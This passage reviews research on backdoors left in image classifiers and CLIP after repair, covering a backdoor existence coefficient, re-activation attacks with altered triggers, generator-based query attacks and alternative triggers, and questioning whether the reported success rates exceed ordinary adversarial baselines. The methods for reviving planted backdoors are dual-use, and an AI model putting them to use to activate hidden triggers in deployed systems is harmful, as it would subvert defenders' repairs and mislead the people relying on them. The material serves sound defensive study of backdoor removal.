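Someone who can only send inputs to a deployed model cannot retune its weights after repair, but can change the trigger. If a slightly different trigger works where the original fails, the repair may have disabled one way of activating the backdoor and left others.

Careless changes tend to weaken a trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that attacks with a fixed pattern in a fixed place can fail when the pattern at test time differs from the one used in training. But an attacker can also strengthen a trigger by changing it deliberately. Min and colleagues, for example, mixed the Blended pattern into images at a strength of 0.1 during training and 0.2 at test time. Tests of repaired models go further and compute the change that strengthens the trigger most.

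The small network from earlier sections shows what such a test can and can't reveal:

$$z = p + v\,\text{ReLU}(uq).$$

Let $q$ now measure how strongly the white square shows, with $q = 1$ for the original square. Suppose a repair has cut $v$ from 2 to 0.4 but left the detector at $u = 3$. A never-poisoned network has no detector, so its $u = 0$. Both networks get a frog with $p = 0.5$ and the white square, and the tester may raise $p$ and $q$ by up to a fixed limit. A score above 2 means "airplane".

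| Limit on the change | Score in the repaired network | Score in the never-poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.36 | 0.80 |
| 1.6 | 5.22 | 2.10 |

A change of 0.3 brings the backdoor back and has little effect on the never-poisoned network. A change of 1.6 makes both networks classify the frog itself as an airplane, which does not require a backdoor. Every ordinary network has adversarial examples, so an altered trigger that works is evidence of a remaining backdoor only to the extent that the same kind of change fails on a network that never had one.

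### The backdoor existence coefficient

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), Zhu and colleagues first looked for the residual backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three networks: the backdoored one ($A$), its repaired version ($D$) and a clean one ($C$). They compute it as follows:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose activations the trigger changes most.
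2. Run triggered images through all three networks, record the activations of the neurons in those positions, and measure how similar the repaired and clean networks' activations are to the backdoored network's.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1, and average over the $N$ layers.

The formula is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

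where $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks in layer $l$, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when two sets of activations agree about which images are alike, and is 1 when the sets are identical. If a layer has a similarity of 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.3 for the clean one, its contribution is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.71.

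Many repaired networks had high coefficients even though the original trigger almost never worked on them. The coefficient was especially high after Feature Shift Tuning, which replaces the final layer. It was lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which all train against worst-case changes. This fits the idea that replacing the final layer disconnects the backdoor from the output but leaves it in the earlier layers.

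The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor remains, though. It uses neurons at the same positions in all three networks, but in a separately trained clean network those neurons may do something unrelated, which lowers $S_{C,A}$ whether or not there is a backdoor. The repaired network started from the backdoored weights and kept their order, so it would resemble the backdoored network to some degree even after a perfect repair. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that hardly respond to the trigger would show how much of the score comes from this shared origin.

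### Attack success with an altered trigger

Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again. The same change had to work on all images and could alter each pixel value by at most 5% of the full range. In one version of the test, they could read the repaired network's weights. In the other, they could only submit images and see the network's scores. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, using a PreAct-ResNet-18 with 10% of the training images poisoned.

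| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

With full access, attack success returned to nearly the level before repair, which averaged 98.26%. Input-Aware after I-BAU was an exception, reaching only 21.78%.

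The query-only search was much less reliable and sometimes made the trigger worse. After NAD, the original Blended trigger still worked 47.64% of the time and the altered one only 14.14%. An attacker would keep the original, so the query-only column doesn't show the best an attacker could do.

An attacker who can't query the network might still repair copies of the backdoored network and use them to compute the change to the trigger. With this approach, average attack success on networks repaired by other methods ranged from 70% to 99.5%. The FT-SAM figures look like a copying error, because they are identical for all seven attacks to those for I-BAU with full access.

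A similar test used the image-text model CLIP with four backdoors planted in it. After fine-tuning, average attack success was 56.84%, and altering the trigger raised it to 92.08%. After CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed for such models, altering the trigger raised it from 26.84% to 80.46%. When each alteration was developed on a model repaired by the other method, attack success was 91.71% on the fine-tuned model and 70.19% on the CleanCLIP model. There was no query-only test on CLIP. Neither repair had fully removed the original backdoors, so these results are weaker evidence of hidden remnants than the CIFAR-10 results.

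Adding random noise to every input worked poorly as a defense against such finely tuned triggers. On a network repaired with FT-SAM, raising the noise from 1% to 5% of the pixel range cut attack success from 90.89% to 74.57%, but also cut clean accuracy from 92.13% to 70.12%.

### How much of this is the backdoor?

Zhu and colleagues also ran the search on clean networks, where it succeeded 85.00% of the time on CIFAR-10. Most of the rise from 4.35% to 95.97% would therefore have happened without any backdoor, so it does not prove that the backdoor was still there.

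To estimate the backdoor's share, let $c$ be the success rate on clean networks and $r$ the average rate on repaired ones. The excess is $r - c$. Dividing it by $r$ gives the share of successes that go beyond what a clean network would allow. That share is bound to be small when $c$ is already close to 100%, so it helps to divide the excess by $1 - c$ as well. The result estimates how many of the images that would resist on a clean network give way on a repaired one. With full access to the weights, the figures are:

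| Network and dataset | Clean, $c$ | Repaired, $r$ | Excess, in points | $(r-c)/r$ | $(r-c)/(1-c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 | 9% | 59% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 | 44% | 52% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 | 21% | 30% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 | 19% | 52% |

About nine in ten of the altered trigger's successes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 can be explained without a backdoor, as can a little over half on Tiny ImageNet. The right-hand column gives stronger evidence of a residual backdoor, since the altered trigger worked in repaired networks on 30% to 59% of the images where it should have failed.

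The excess is even smaller when the searcher can only query the network. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the query-only search succeeded 56.98% of the time on clean networks and 59.93% on repaired ones. On Tiny ImageNet the rates were 14.02% and 40.81%, so the backdoor could account for about two-thirds of the successes there.

The CIFAR-10 averages for repaired networks also include two methods that often failed. After Neural Cleanse, four of the seven original triggers still worked at least 97% of the time, and NAD left three working between 48% and 75% of the time. For the other four repairs, altered triggers worked on average 92.2% of the time with full access and 58.5% with queries only, which reduces the gaps to about 7 and 1.5 points, respectively.

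Results varied widely between repairs. After FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning, the full-access search did about 11 points better than on a clean network. After I-BAU it did no better, at 84.77%. The query-only search did worse on networks repaired with SAU, at 43.23%, than on clean ones.

Even so, I-BAU and SAU may have left a backdoor in place. Both train the network to resist worst-case changes to images, which should make any network harder to fool. That general gain in robustness could hide a backdoor that still helps the search. Other repairs might make a network easier to fool. As in the retuning test, the control used clean, unrepaired networks, so it can't separate the backdoor's effect from these side effects of repair.

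The result also depends on the size of the allowed change. With a large enough limit, the search succeeded almost every time on every repaired network, and with a very small one it rarely did. As in the small network above, the informative limits lie between these extremes, where the search still fails on a never-poisoned network. The 5% limit seems too large for CIFAR-10. Comparing success rates for repaired and never-poisoned networks across a range of limits would give better evidence than comparing them at one.

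Zhu and colleagues offer some further evidence that the backdoor contributes to an altered trigger's success. For most attacks, repaired networks with a higher existence coefficient were also easier to fool, although each correlation is based on only a handful of repairs. The pattern is hard to see in the averages. FT-SAM's networks had relatively low coefficients and Feature Shift Tuning's had high ones, but the altered triggers worked about equally well on both.

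In slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues compare the altered trigger with a general perturbation that doesn't build on the original trigger. They report that the altered trigger activates the network in much the same way as the original, while the general perturbation works differently. Searching from the original trigger also finds a successful change faster, and the result withstands random noise better. This is the right comparison because an ordinary adversarial perturbation should gain little from the trigger's presence. The slides give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

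### A test designed to spare clean networks

Min and colleagues ran into the same problem in their own test, which builds on retuning. Retuning the weights makes their repaired networks respond to the original trigger again, and they tested whether changing the input instead could have the same effect. They trained a generator to produce a small perturbation for each image, so that the repaired network's output on the perturbed image matches the retuned network's output on the unperturbed image.

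The perturbations in the first version of this test also fooled a clean network, so the researchers added a penalty for perturbations that change a reference network's predictions. Because a clean network might not be available, they used the network they had repaired with the true trigger as the reference. With this penalty, the perturbations raised attack success on repaired CIFAR-10 networks by 66.13 points on average, while success on a clean network stayed low. Perturbed images without the trigger also seldom received the attacker's label.

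This is better evidence of a residual backdoor than a high success rate alone, but it isn't conclusive. Adversarial examples made for one network often fail on another, and the penalty favors perturbations that fail on the clean network, so their failure there doesn't show that they use a backdoor in the repaired one. A stronger test would be to run the whole procedure, including the penalty, against a never-poisoned network and see how far attack success rises.

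The result for images without the trigger has a similar weakness. The generator takes each image as input, so it could learn to detect the trigger and fool the network only when the trigger is present. The attack's dependence on the trigger would then come from the generator rather than from the network's backdoor. Adding a perturbation made for a triggered image to the same image without the trigger would test this.

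The attack requires more than the paper's phrase "solely through model querying" suggests, because training the generator takes a retuned copy of the repaired network and another network repaired with the true trigger. The attacker knows the trigger and could make both from the original backdoored network, but wouldn't know which repair the defender had used. When Min and colleagues applied perturbations made for one repair to networks repaired by other methods, average attack success was 32.1%, which is a more relevant figure for an outside attacker than the 66-point rise.

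The test also depends on retuning having worked. Additional experiments with other poisoning rates and network designs included only repairs whose networks regained a high attack success rate after retuning, so they don't show whether an altered trigger might work on a network that is slow to relearn.

### Alternative triggers

An altered trigger is a modified version of the original pattern. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), by Abad and colleagues, studies whether patterns that look quite different from the original can activate the same backdoor. Such a pattern, which they call an alternative trigger, moves the network's internal features into the same region as the original trigger does, where the network gives the attacker's label.

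To find that region, they use the backdoor direction mentioned earlier, measured in the features just before the final layer:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean features of images with and without the trigger. If $w_t$ holds the final layer's weights for the target class, a pattern that shifts an image's features by $s$ raises the target's score by $w_t^\top s$. In the backdoored networks, $w_t$ points strongly along $d$, so any pattern that pushes the features along $d$ helps the target class. Many patterns can do this, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the network reduces them to 512 features.

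The direction $d$ was tested on a BadNets network with 100 CIFAR-10 images by moving their features along $d$ while leaving the images unchanged. Moving the features 60% as far as the trigger usually does raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%.

This confirms that $d$ leads to the target class, but not that it does so only through the backdoor. The final layer must also classify genuine members of that class, so moving features towards those of real airplanes should raise the airplane score in any network. The formal definition doesn't separate the two routes, because at one point it counts all features that get the target label as part of the backdoor region, which would include those of a genuine airplane. Comparing $d$ with the direction towards genuine target-class images would show how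 much the two routes differ.

The search for alternative triggers computes a separate change for each image, rewarding both the attacker's label and movement along $d$. Abad and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 networks after two repairs: BAN, which fine-tunes the network under worst-case noise in its neurons, and NAD. Their version of NAD used a better teacher than most defenders could obtain, trained on the full dataset without poison. The table gives attack success for a ResNet-18.

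| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

They also tried unlearning the known trigger by fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance in most cases, though not for the Input-Aware attack. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective, and a new search on the repaired network again found strong ones.

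The objection about ordinary adversarial examples is stronger here. The clean networks were tested only with the original trigger, which worked no better than chance. The search for alternative triggers was never run on a network that hadn't been poisoned, so the table has no baseline for how often the search succeeds without a backdoor. A change made for a single image is also easier to find than one that must work on all images, and even changes that had to work on all images fooled clean CIFAR-10 networks 85% of the time in experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

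Other results in the paper suggest that much of the success doesn't depend on the backdoor. Before any repair, an ordinary adversarial search aimed at the target class did about as well as the one guided by $d$. With the largest changes allowed, the ordinary search succeeded on 94% to 100% of images in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, and the guided search on 92% to 100%. The WaNet backdoor worked only 60.29% of the time with its real trigger, yet the guided search reached 100%. Abad and colleagues reply that the guided search stays closer to the backdoor direction, which it did in all their settings. But the search is rewarded for staying close, and its closeness doesn't show that the network needed the backdoor to give the wrong answer.

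The finding on known-trigger unlearning also fits poorly with the retuning test, in which networks that Min and colleagues had repaired with the true trigger relearned the backdoor about as slowly as a never-poisoned network. If such a repair removes most of the backdoor, the alternative triggers that still work after it are probably, in large part, ordinary adversarial examples. However, the two studies used different networks and training recipes, so the repair may have worked better in one of them.

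When Abad and colleagues searched for worst-case images that produced any wrong answer, rather than the attacker's, the backdoored networks rarely chose the target class. For WaNet, only 1.03% of images were classified as the target. Some repairs use this kind of search, and a defender who sees no drift towards one class during it can't conclude that the network is clean.

Abad and colleagues also tried to repair backdoored networks by fine-tuning them on inputs with alternative triggers and correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, alternative triggers still worked 96% to 99% of the time after this repair for BadNets, WaNet and Blended. For Input-Aware the rate was 17.76%, but an ordinary search with changes of the same size had reached only 22.34% before the repair, so there was little to remove. They conclude that the backdoor region is too broad to remove one trigger at a time. A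 network that was never poisoned might well give the same result, since brief fine-tuning on one batch of adversarial examples usually leaves a network vulnerable to new ones.
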